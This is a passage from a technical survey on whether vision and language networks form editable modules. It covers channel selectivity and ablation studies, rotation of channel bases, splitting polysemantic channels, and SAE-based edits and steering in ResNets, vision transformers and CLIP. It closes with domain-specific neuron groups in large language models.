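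The training task also affects which detectors a network develops. AlexNets trained to recognise places had more detectors than ones trained to recognise objects, probably because a scene contains many objects. An AlexNet trained to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input had no colour.

### Do selective channels matter more?

A label describes what a channel responds to, not whether the network needs it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units with the clearest preferences are also the most important. They measured preference for a class rather than for a concept such as "bed". If $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's mean activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its mean activation on all the others,

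$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}} .$$

This is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. It undervalues some informative units. In a network with 1,000 classes, a channel that is equally active on 500 of them and inactive on the rest scores only 0.33, although it narrows the possible classes by half.

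Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and compared the damage to the whole network with each unit's selectivity. The rank correlation was 0.095 in an MLP trained on MNIST and −0.428 in an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. Depth alone may explain part of the correlation across all layers, since selectivity rises with depth while the damage from removing a channel falls. They suggested that selective units might harm a network, but noted that they had not tested selectivity for features.

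They removed channels by setting them to zero because setting them to their mean did more damage. Li and Janson found the opposite in GPT-2 Small.

Training also affects how robust a network is to losing channels. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as channels were removed than networks with the same architecture that had learned true labels. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activity during training, made networks more robust to removal and their channels less selective.

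### Damage to single classes

In their ablation study, Zhou and colleagues replied that removing a channel can do damage that overall accuracy doesn't show. Removing the bed channel from AlexNet lowered accuracy over all 365 kinds of place from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Every class has the same number of test images, so an overall fall of 0.2 points means a net loss of about 73 points when the changes in all the classes are added together. The losses in these two classes equal roughly half of that, though rounding makes the estimate imprecise.

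Effects like the bed channel's were common. More than half the channels in its layer each lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. The largest drop among 365 classes will be sizable even after a harmless change, because each class has only 200 test images. But the researchers also ablated random directions in the same layer, and the largest drops were smaller than those from removing channels. The same was true in the last stage of ResNet-18. This is good evidence that these networks arrange class information along their channels to some extent.

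One channel still carries only part of what the network uses to recognise a class. Removing channels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class, lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average after five channels and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random channels had almost no effect. Disabling one class in this layer would mean removing perhaps 10 to 15 channels, and the study does not report how much that would reduce accuracy on other classes.

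A channel's concept labels give some idea of which class will be damaged most by removing it. A simple classifier that used the channel's overlap with each concept picked the most damaged of the 365 classes 38.7% of the time in networks it had not seen. This is far better than guessing, but still wrong in most cases.

Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, accepted the point about single classes but described the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its largest drop in accuracy on any one class as relatively weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22, or about 5% of the variance. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. The two groups' results are compatible, because removing a channel often does specific damage, but the channel's selectivity is a poor guide to how much.

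Training also affects how specific the damage is. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet with dropout on the channels of the last convolutional layer. Removing any one of those channels then did much less damage to the class it affected most, while channels one layer earlier became more important to single classes. Dropout also made some networks' weight graphs more clusterable, so it can make a network's weights look more modular while making single channels less class-specific.

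### Training without selective channels

Ablation shows whether a trained network relies on a unit, but not whether it had to learn that kind of unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They averaged the selectivity index over all channels and layers, and added it to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \cdot \text{mean selectivity} .$$

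A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. The table shows results with the penalty.

| Network and data | Selectivity, ordinary training | Selectivity, with penalty | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | None detectable |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
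| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | −2 points |

A VGG network lost about one percentage point of accuracy when the penalty cut its selectivity tenfold. Rewarding selectivity did far more harm. Even the smallest reward lowered ResNet-18's accuracy, and the largest reduced it from 52% to about 25%.

The penalty could reduce selectivity in individual channels but leave it intact in linear combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this by searching each layer for the most selective combinations. They found less selectivity as the penalty got stronger, so it had not simply moved off the channel axes. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the amount they found hardly changed. The bed channel was in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so the evidence that networks can do without selectivity is weakest in the part of the network where the class-specific damage was clearest.

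The experiment also answers a different question from the ablations, because a network that can learn to do without selective channels may still depend on them if ordinary training produces them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), a position paper, describes a test for this dependence. Researchers would first remove the units that respond to curves, for example, and check whether accuracy on round objects falls in proportion to the units' selectivity. They would then remove the direction, across all units, that best represents curves. If removing the direction does more damage, the network relies more on the distributed representation. The random directions in the AlexNet study are a weaker comparison because they were not chosen to represent beds.

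### Rotating the channels

The dissection method can also test whether the channel axes are special. In a 2017 study, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and labelled the resulting directions as if they were channels. The number of different concepts detected fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotation destroyed no information. When the researchers retrained the later layers, accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotated channels and 51.9% with the original ones.

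Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. They measured the output of a residual block after it was added to the network's running sum. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU at this point, rotation again reduced the share of interpretable channels. In a ResNet-50 without this ReLU, the share stayed flat, and in ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function there, it rose. Inside the residual blocks of ResNet-50, the share also tended to rise with rotation.

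A ReLU can create a privileged basis, which would explain most of these results. Godfrey and colleagues make the idea exact by looking for invertible matrices $A$ that can pass through the nonlinearity $\sigma$, meaning that some matrix $B$ satisfies

$$\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for every } x .$$

For a ReLU, $A$ can only reorder the channels and multiply each by a positive number. Without a nonlinearity, $A$ can be any invertible matrix. This is consistent with the fall in AlexNet and the ordinary ResNet-50, and with the flat result in the modified ResNet-50. It may also explain the results inside the blocks, if the convolution outputs measured there had not yet passed through a ReLU.

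It does not explain why the share rises in ConvNeXt. One possible reason is the measure used. The AlexNet study counted distinct concepts, while the later one reports the share of channels that detect any concept. If a few very active channels respond to the sky, a rotation mixes their signal into many directions, and each of these could count as a sky detector. The share would then rise without the layer representing anything new. Both networks without the final activation function also had far fewer interpretable channels before rotation, so the share rose from a low level.

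The ReLU is probably not the only cause. The researchers trained the modified ResNet-50 themselves but downloaded the ordinary one, so the training recipes also differed. In the earlier study of ResNet-20, the axes of separately trained copies matched about as well without the ReLU after each addition as with it. Batch normalisation also reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet considerably, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. All these rotation results concern labels. Godfrey and colleagues did not ablate the rotated directions, so their experiment does not show that removing a channel from ConvNeXt does less specific damage than removing a random direction.

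### Separate channels for faces and objects

A group of channels may form a module even if no single channel does. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, using face and object recognition, which rely on partly separate regions of the human brain. Networks trained on only one task did poorly on the other. A convolutional network trained on both did well on both, and the researchers lesioned its filters to test whether the tasks shared them.

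The network had largely split into two systems, although nothing in the architecture separated the tasks in advance. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* reports that the early stages did general visual processing, while the final stages contained components dedicated to faces. This is stronger evidence of functional modularity than the groups Hod and colleagues found by clustering, which were no more class-specific than random groups. Unlike those groups, the filters lesioned here were chosen by what they do for a task rather than by their wiring.

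How much a network separates two tasks depends on what the tasks are. In a talk on this work, Dobs reported less segregation when the second task was recognising food or cars instead of faces. Faces all share one layout, and telling them apart requires fine distinctions that help little in telling a chair from a dog. A convolutional network may therefore have a separable face system but no separable car system, in which case testing only faces would overstate how modular the architecture is.

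### Splitting a channel that does two jobs

Polysemantic channels, which respond to unrelated concepts, remain a problem whichever whole channels are removed. For example, channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) split such channels using activations in the previous layer. If clocks and cauliflowers activate the channel through different earlier channels, its incoming weights can be divided between two new channels, one for each concept.

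They first find channels that contribute noticeably to two classes. For each class, they calculate how much every earlier channel contributes to the channel in question, and they treat the channel as polysemantic if the two lists of contributions have a cosine similarity below 0.5. For clocks and cauliflowers it was 0.47. They then sort the incoming weights into a clock part $w_1$, a cauliflower part $w_2$ and a shared part $w_s$, and build three new channels:

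$$c_1 = (w_1 + w_s)\cdot h, \qquad c_2 = (w_2 + w_s)\cdot h, \qquad c_3 = w_s \cdot h,$$

where $h$ is the activity of the earlier layer. The original channel is exactly $c_1 + c_2 - c_3$, so the split does not change the network's output.

Across all the polysemantic channels found in this layer, the new channels reached 114% and 125% of the original activation on images of their own concept, and −9% and −21% on images of the other concept. The separation is good but incomplete, so deleting the cauliflower channel would still shift the signal for clocks by roughly a tenth or a fifth.

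The formula also shows that deleting $c_2$ alone would remove the shared part along with the cauliflower part, leaving $c_1 - c_3 = w_1 \cdot h$. Keeping the shared part requires deleting both $c_2$ and $c_3$. The shared part was close to zero on images of the two classes, but it may matter for other classes. Hesse and colleagues measured activations but did not delete any of the new channels, so whether the split allows a cleaner edit is still untested. The method also relies on class labels to find the two concepts, which limits it mainly to late layers.

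In the late layers of a ReLU classifier, a channel is a reasonable first target for an edit, because removing it often reduces accuracy on a few classes much more than on the rest. A channel is rarely a complete module, because other channels usually support the same class and it may also support unrelated ones. Where no activation function favours the channel axes, as at ConvNeXt's residual output, there is little reason to prefer channels to learned directions, such as Saha and colleagues' content and style subspaces.

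## Vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

In a late convolutional layer, the ReLU encourages features to align with individual channels, and each value belongs to one place in the image. The residual stream of a vision transformer has neither advantage, because no activation function acts on it directly and attention can move information between any two patches. Transformer features might therefore be harder to edit, but few researchers have tested this by applying the same method to both families. Those who have mostly applied it just before the output, where the two differ least.

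### The same weight edit in a ResNet and a transformer

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, edited a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16, after fine-tuning both on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. Flovik trained an SAE on the activations just before the final classifier, 512 numbers in the ResNet and 768 in the transformer. The next step was to find the SAE feature most active on each class and weaken it permanently by shrinking the classifier's weights. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight from coordinate $j$ to class $i$, and $c_j$ is the feature's decoder entry for that coordinate, the new weight is

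$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\; 1 - \alpha\,|c_j|),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In both networks, suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to near zero and left the other nine classes largely unaffected. The edit worked on the other classes too.

This is a fairly easy test. The edited layer is a linear classifier in both networks, so neither attention nor convolution comes after the edit. Zeroing a class's weights would also disable it, without the need to find any feature. In the ResNet, a simple weight edit built from one example image did about as well, and so did steering with the same SAE feature. Flovik also tried CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but only with the ResNet. On CIFAR-100, features overlapped more between classes, and strong edits affected other classes more.

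The two networks differed in how much suppression they needed. For each image, Flovik computed the strength at which the correct class's score, leaving out its bias, reaches zero. With $x_j$ for the activations, a linear approximation gives

$$\alpha_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} x_j}{\sum_j |c_j|\, w_{ij} x_j} .$$

Suppose two coordinates contribute 6 and 2 to the score for "church", and the feature's entries there are 0.5 and 0.1. The estimate is 8/3.2 = 2.5. But the first weight reaches zero at $\alpha = 2$ and cannot fall further, so the score does not reach zero until $\alpha = 10$. If another class has a fixed score of 3, the prediction changes at about $\alpha = 1.6$.

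The linear estimate was reasonable for the ResNet but far too low for the transformer. The transformer's thresholds also varied more between classes, and its predictions usually changed well before the score reached zero. Flovik suggests that vision transformers have a more curved representation space and less confident scores. The edit may also contribute to these differences, because it works coordinate by coordinate. If all the entries $c_j$ had the same size, the edit would shrink every weight equally and, ignoring biases, leave the ranking of the classes unchanged. It is therefore probably more selective when a feature's direction is concentrated on a few coordinates, which a ReLU makes more likely.

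Training could also explain the difference. When Flovik fine-tuned the ResNet with batches of 8 to 16 images, all classes lost accuracy at similar edit strengths. With batches of 64 to 128, these strengths varied more between classes, and the edit could fully suppress only some classes. Both networks in the main comparison used batches of 16, but the transformer had a lower learning rate, half as many epochs and an SAE with ten times the sparsity penalty.

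One edit in the ResNet also shows how redundancy protects accuracy on a class. Churches and some old petrol pumps both activated a "tower" feature. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, which have other recognisable parts such as steeples and stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, which was unexpected given the feature's label.

### How many features a prediction needs

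In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared four ImageNet classifiers by counting the features each needs for a prediction. A feature is one coordinate of the input vector to the final classification layer, with positive and negative values counted separately. For each image, they ranked the coordinates from largest to smallest contribution to the predicted class, $w_{cj}\, x_j$. They then added each coordinate's contributions to the scores of all classes, in that order, until the originally predicted class had the highest score.

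| Model | Family | Coordinates | Needed per image (median) | Different features used per class (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 2,048 | 1 | 7 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | 1,024 | 4 | 81 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 768 | 3 | 95 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 768 | 7 | 133 |

ResNet-50 differs clearly from the transformers, but ConvNeXt, which is also convolutional, resembles them, so attention cannot be the whole explanation. Geng and colleagues suggest that the activation function may also matter. ResNet-50 uses ReLUs, so its final activations cannot be negative, while ConvNeXt and the transformers use GELU, a smoother function that lets some negative values through. ResNet-50 also has more coordinates to divide between the classes. ResNets were the exception in Saha and colleagues' test of content and style too, but in that test they looked less modular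 than the other networks.

Removing one feature may leave the prediction unchanged even when the count is one. Suppose each of five features adds 3 to the score for "fox" and 1 to the score for "dog". The first feature alone is enough for "fox" to win by 3 to 1, but without it "fox" still wins by 12 to 4. The count measures how many features are sufficient for a prediction, not how many an edit must remove to disable a class.

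Some features also serve many classes. One ConvNeXt coordinate was among the needed features for at least 1% of the images in 534 of the 1,000 classes, and one Swin coordinate met the same threshold in 327. Removing either could cause side effects across many classes. ResNet-50 has this problem too, since one of its coordinates responds to both fox ears and church tops.

Geng and colleagues checked what each feature responds to by blurring parts of the image until the feature fell below a threshold. On 100 images per model, this worked for 99.3% of the features tested in ViT-B/16 and 89.9% in ResNet-50. The blurred regions covered a median of 24% of the image for the transformer and 46% for the ResNet. These figures do not show that the transformer's features are more modular. In the ResNet, a similar search with randomly placed rectangles succeeded 81% of the time, so blurring a large area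 is often enough wherever it falls. The check also intervenes on the image rather than the feature, so it shows what evidence a feature depends on but not what removing the feature would do.

### Does a sparse autoencoder keep the useful information?

An SAE's features can be good targets for editing only if they preserve the information the network has learned. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the final outputs of a ResNet and two transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2 learns from images without labels. They then trained a linear classifier on ImageNet, using either these outputs or the SAE's features, and tested it on ImageNet photographs and on unusual images of the same classes. Each table cell gives the accuracy without the SAE, then with it.

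| Encoder | ImageNet | Sketches | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 80.1% → 78.3% | 28.8% → 25.4% | 27.3% → 23.2% |
| CLIP | 79.7% → 81.9% | 53.5% → 53.8% | 57.5% → 55.8% |
| DINOv2 | 83.2% → 83.8% | 62.2% → 63.4% | 75.2% → 66.3% |

The SAE made the ResNet worse on these three sets and two others, but usually improved the transformers. The largest loss in the table, however, is DINOv2's on artistic renditions. Olson and colleagues attribute the ResNet's losses to its training data, because it was trained only on ImageNet while the other two models were trained on broader data.

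All three SAEs in this comparison also had the same sparsity weight, which does not make them equally sparse. Doubling the size of all activations and features multiplies the squared reconstruction error by four but the sparsity penalty by only two, so the same weight is effectively weaker in an encoder with larger activations. The experiment measures how well a classifier can read the features, not the effect of editing them.

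### Comparisons by eye and by hiding parts of images

Earlier researchers compared the two families without SAEs. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could understand single units. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to pick which of two new images activated it more strongly. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models.

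Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. ViT and ConvNeXt scored slightly below GoogLeNet, a much older convolutional network, but most differences between models were not statistically significant. Accuracy fell sharply when the two new images activated the unit less extremely, so 80% overstates how well people understood the units.

The comparison may have favoured the transformers somewhat. Zimmermann and colleagues took transformer units only from the MLPs, but for most convolutional networks they also included units from the outputs of residual connections, where individual axes can be less meaningful. More importantly, the ratings measure something close to selectivity, and in convolutional networks selectivity only weakly predicted the damage from ablation.

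In 2022, Mingqi Jiang and colleagues reported that transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, tended to make compositional decisions, combining evidence from many parts of an image. Older convolutional networks were more disjunctive, meaning that any of several small sets of parts could be enough for a confident prediction. The researchers hid parts of the image but did not intervene on features. A disjunctive decision could come from separate features for a bird's head and wing, or from one feature that responds to either, and these two cases would require different edits.

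### Steering features in CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how precisely one can steer a transformer's output with a single feature. They set an SAE feature to a fixed strength in every patch and compared the resulting image vector with CLIP's vectors for 5,000 words. A softmax turned the similarities into probabilities. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ for image $i$ before steering and $\tilde P_i(v)$ the probability afterwards, the steerability of feature $f$ over $N$ images is

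$$S_f = \sum_v \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\tilde P_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2 .$$

Squaring gives concentrated changes a higher score. If no word had much probability before steering, and steering spreads the probability evenly over $n$ words, each word contributes $(1/n)^2$ and the sum is $n \cdot (1/n)^2 = 1/n$. A feature that moves all the probability to "dragon" scores about 1, while one that divides it equally among four words scores 0.25. Joseph and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to an even spread over fewer than ten words.

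In the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, 1,322 of 12,000 SAE features (11%) passed. About 100 of them moved nearly all the probability to one word. A sample of a quarter of the features gave access to about 11% of the vocabulary, compared with about 1% for a sample of a quarter of the layer's neurons.

The SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had neurons, however, so the samples contained about 12,000 features and 192 neurons. This makes the SAE's roughly elevenfold advantage in coverage less impressive. The proportion of steerable components was similar for features and neurons, so most of the advantage seems to come from the number of directions. Testing 12,000 random directions would show how much of the coverage depends on the SAE having found meaningful ones. Random directions might do fairly well, because very strong steering in any direction tends to concentrate a softmax on a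 few words. The researchers used a strength of 150, beyond which the output stopped changing.

The score depends only on how many words gain probability, not on whether they are related, so a high score does not prove that a feature has one coherent meaning. A feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally scores 0.5, as does one that promotes "helicopter" and "aircraft". A coherent feature can also score low. One feature raised the probabilities of "sand", "desert" and "beach" with none dominant, perhaps because the vocabulary lacked the right word.

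As a remedy, Joseph and colleagues propose measuring the average distance of the promoted words from the centre of the vocabulary. But their justification assumes that word vectors have length one and are spread evenly around zero. Every word would then be about one unit from the centre, so the measure would be the same for coherent and incoherent features. It would work better to average the promoted words' vectors and measure the length of the result. For two equally promoted words, this length is close to 1 if they mean nearly the same thing and about 0.71 if their vectors are at right angles.

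Removing features gave more practical evidence that interventions work. Writing "tiger" on a photograph can make CLIP classify the photograph as a tiger. Joseph and colleagues looked for features that were more active on images with such text and set 495 of the 49,152 features to zero. Accuracy on three sets of images with misleading text rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points.

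Joseph and colleagues also removed SAE features for blond hair from a classifier that sorted celebrity photographs by gender. In the best layers, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, compared with at most 78.9% when they removed neurons. The reported accuracies change in steps of 1/180, so the SAE gain probably amounts to six photographs. They tested no convolutional network, so their results cannot show whether transformers benefit more from SAEs than convolutional networks do.

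### A feature can fire away from its evidence

Attention complicates edits that target one part of an image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a CLIP feature named "Despair". In one image it was most active on a patch of empty floor, although the evidence for it was a pile of spilled pills elsewhere.

A simplified attention head shows how this happens. If $x_q$ is the vector for patch $q$, $a_{pq}$ the attention from patch $p$ to patch $q$, and $V$ the matrix that transforms the copied information, the new vector for patch $p$ is

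$$h_p = x_p + \sum_q a_{pq}\, V x_q .$$

An SAE feature with reading direction $w$ measures $w \cdot h_p$. Suppose the floor patch contains no evidence of despair, so $w \cdot x_{\text{floor}} = 0$. If the pills provide $w \cdot V x_{\text{pills}} = 5$ and the floor patch attends to them with weight 0.8, the feature's strength on the floor is $0.8 \times 5 = 4$. The feature may still be inactive on the pills, because the matrix $V$ can turn information about pills into information about despair while copying it.

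Clamping the feature to zero on the pills would then do nothing. Clamping it on the floor would remove it there, but other patches may have copied the same evidence. If the class token, which CLIP uses to produce its output, attends to the pills with a weight of 0.5, the feature still has a strength of 2.5 in that token. Removing the feature completely requires editing every copy or intervening before the attention layer. Joseph and colleagues avoided this problem by steering all patches at once, but this method can't control where in the image the edit applies.

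A convolutional layer with 3×3 filters moves information only to neighbouring positions. Many layers together can spread it across most of an image, so convolutional features are not strictly local. Still, the short range of each layer may partly explain why Bau and colleagues could add a door at a chosen spot in a generated image by changing the convolutional generator's channels at that spot.

Han and colleagues used attribution methods to trace a feature's activation back to the input patches. To check the results, they started with a blank image and added patches in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster with the attribution ranking than when they first added the patches where the feature was most active. A mostly blank image is an unusual input, but this applies to both rankings.

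Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand, and they acknowledge that their judgements were subjective. In CLIP ViT-L/14, features that fired away from their evidence were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. With only 100 features, the true share could plausibly be between 8% and 22%. Most features still fired near their evidence, so a local edit may often work, but they did not test any edits, and a feature that fires near its evidence may still have copies elsewhere.

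### Concepts and neurons shared across models

If separately trained networks learn the same features, an edit developed in one might carry over to another. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary of 6,144 concepts on three vision transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP, which learns from captions as CLIP does, and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet. Each model $i$ has its own encoder and decoder but shares the list of concepts. At each step they encode one model's activations $A^{(i)}$ into concept strengths $Z$ and try to reconstruct the activations of all three models:

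$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \big\lVert A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)} \big\rVert, \qquad Z = \text{encoder}_i\big(A^{(i)}\big),$$

where $D^{(j)}$ contains model $j$'s directions for the shared concepts. A concept found in only one model helps little with the other two, so training favours concepts that all three have.

More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in all three models, but not always on the same inputs. When a concept was active in DINOv2, it was active in all three models 27% of the time on average, compared with 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP. The figure was above 50% for roughly the 100 most important concepts, ranked by how much they contribute to reconstructing the activations rather than how much they affect behaviour.

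When Thasarathan and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs separately on each model, the SAEs recovered only some of these concepts. With a cosine similarity above 0.5 counted as a match, 23% of the concepts had a matching direction in the SAE for SigLIP, 26% in the one for DINOv2 and 38% in the one for ViT. Shared training may reveal real common features that separate SAEs miss, or it may combine different features to help reconstruct several models' activations at once. Changing one concept and checking whether all three models respond in the same way would help distinguish these possibilities. All three models are transformers, so the study does not show whether a convolutional network would share the concepts.

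Some concepts were unique to DINOv2, including converging perspective lines and tilted views. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that these come from its training, which requires it to produce consistent representations of different crops of the same image. These concepts may not be typical of transformers.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons that recur in separately trained transformers. They compared MLP neurons after the activation function, where the axes are meaningful. Two neurons matched if each was the one in its model that correlated best with the other on the same inputs. In vision models from 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the number of matches grew with the number of neurons $N$ roughly as $N^{0.5}$ to $N^{0.7}$. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many neurons would give about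 four times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match would fall by about 60%. Language models followed a similar pattern, while untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

They explain this with a model of how a network divides limited capacity between features. The feature ranked $r$ has importance $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and $s_r$ measures how cleanly a single neuron represents it. The network maximises

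$$\sum_r r^{-\beta} \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N ,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. At the optimum, a little more capacity must be equally valuable for every feature that receives any, so $r^{-\beta}/(1+s_r)$ is the same for all of them. This gives $s_r = (r_0/r)^\beta - 1$ up to a cutoff rank $r_0$, and zero beyond it. The total capacity used grows as $r_0^\beta$, so $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, and so does the number of features clean enough to match between models. The observed exponents correspond to $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

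The model also predicts that as networks grow, more of the recurring neurons will respond to a single visual feature, while the rest will still respond to a mixture. To test this in CLIP models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the images that most activated each neuron and asked whether those images shared one visual feature. In larger models, GPT-5.4 found a shared feature for a higher proportion of the recurring neurons and a lower proportion of the others. This may help explain why Zimmermann and colleagues saw no benefit from scale. They sampled units at random, so their samples from larger networks would contain a smaller share of recurring neurons. Their models were also much smaller, and most were convolutional.

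One recurring neuron in a language model identified JavaScript among code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, while a non-recurring neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09. Larger models therefore seem to have more clean neurons to edit, but a neuron chosen at random is less likely to be one of them. Dravid and colleagues also found that ablating the recurring neurons together sharply reduced a model's performance. This shows that the group matters, but testing whether the model would lose JavaScript and keep its other languages would require removing the JavaScript neuron alone.

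## Neuron groups and backup computation in transformer language models

A few MLP neurons in language models respond very selectively to one property, as the JavaScript neuron does. Most edits are meant to change broader abilities, such as arithmetic or working out what another person feels, and a group of neurons is the natural target for these.

### Four domains in six large models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They chose these domains to match networks that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly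 but have different right answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =".

For each task, they used attribution patching to estimate every MLP neuron's effect on the answer and kept the top 0.1%, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

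For sets of equal size, these figures mean that two tasks share roughly 23% of their top neurons if they are in the same domain and 6% if they are in different domains. Two random sets would share 0.1%. Even tasks in the same domain therefore have mostly different top neurons. The overlap across domains is still far above chance, perhaps because some neurons matter for almost any answer. Clustering the tasks by overlap recovered the four domains fairly well, with a score of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

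Han and colleagues then took the top neurons for one task and, while the model performed another task, replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the other prompt of the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain of the disturbed neurons | Tasks | Drop within the domain | Drop in other domains |
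|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 |

The result for social reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The average also depends heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 ordered within-domain pairs. Weighting the domains equally lowers the average from 25.9 to about 19. Many of the formal tasks are also closely related, such as adding two numbers and adding three, so their shared neurons are less surprising.

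The size of the drop depends even more on the kind of intervention. Inserting values from the other prompt removes information and also adds evidence for the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also set the neurons to zero or to their mean. The drop within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 6.2 and 8.0, respectively, and the drop within physical reasoning shrank from 14.9 to 3.7 and 1.8. Drops in other domains shrank to less than one point. The neurons are therefore still specific to their domain, but the model usually gets the answer right without them.

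Removing more neurons increases the effect but makes it less specific. When the researchers enlarged the groups in the same model from the top 0.1% to the top 5%, again using values from the other prompt, the drop within a domain rose from 18.3 to 43.0 points, and the drop across domains rose from 2.0 to 16.6.

The four groups could simply reflect shared vocabulary, since physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention people. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2 Small. The model got both prompts right in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3 to 9% of the pairs in the other domains, where it mostly preferred the same answer for both prompts. Its overlap was 2.7 times higher within domains than across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6. Han and colleagues conclude that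 the modules appear only when a model can do the tasks.

GPT-2 Small is a noisy comparison, however, because 0.1% of its MLP neurons is only 37 neurons. As a more direct control, the researchers clustered the tasks by how similar their prompts are in meaning, which recovered the domains much less well than neuron overlap did (0.39 against 0.78). After they adjusted for this similarity, tasks in the same domain still tended to have higher neuron overlap, but the relationship was considerably weaker.

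### Searching without predefined tasks

Choosing domains in advance limits which modules one can find. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models, together with a collection of prompts, into up to 20 modules. Their algorithm moves neurons and prompts between modules to increase average activation within modules while keeping the modules similar in size. It found modules for programming, mathematics and writing, and it split programming into narrower skills when the number of modules increased. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a linear classifier using the average activations of 15 modules identified a prompt's category 82% of the time, compared with 79% when k-means clustering supplied the modules.

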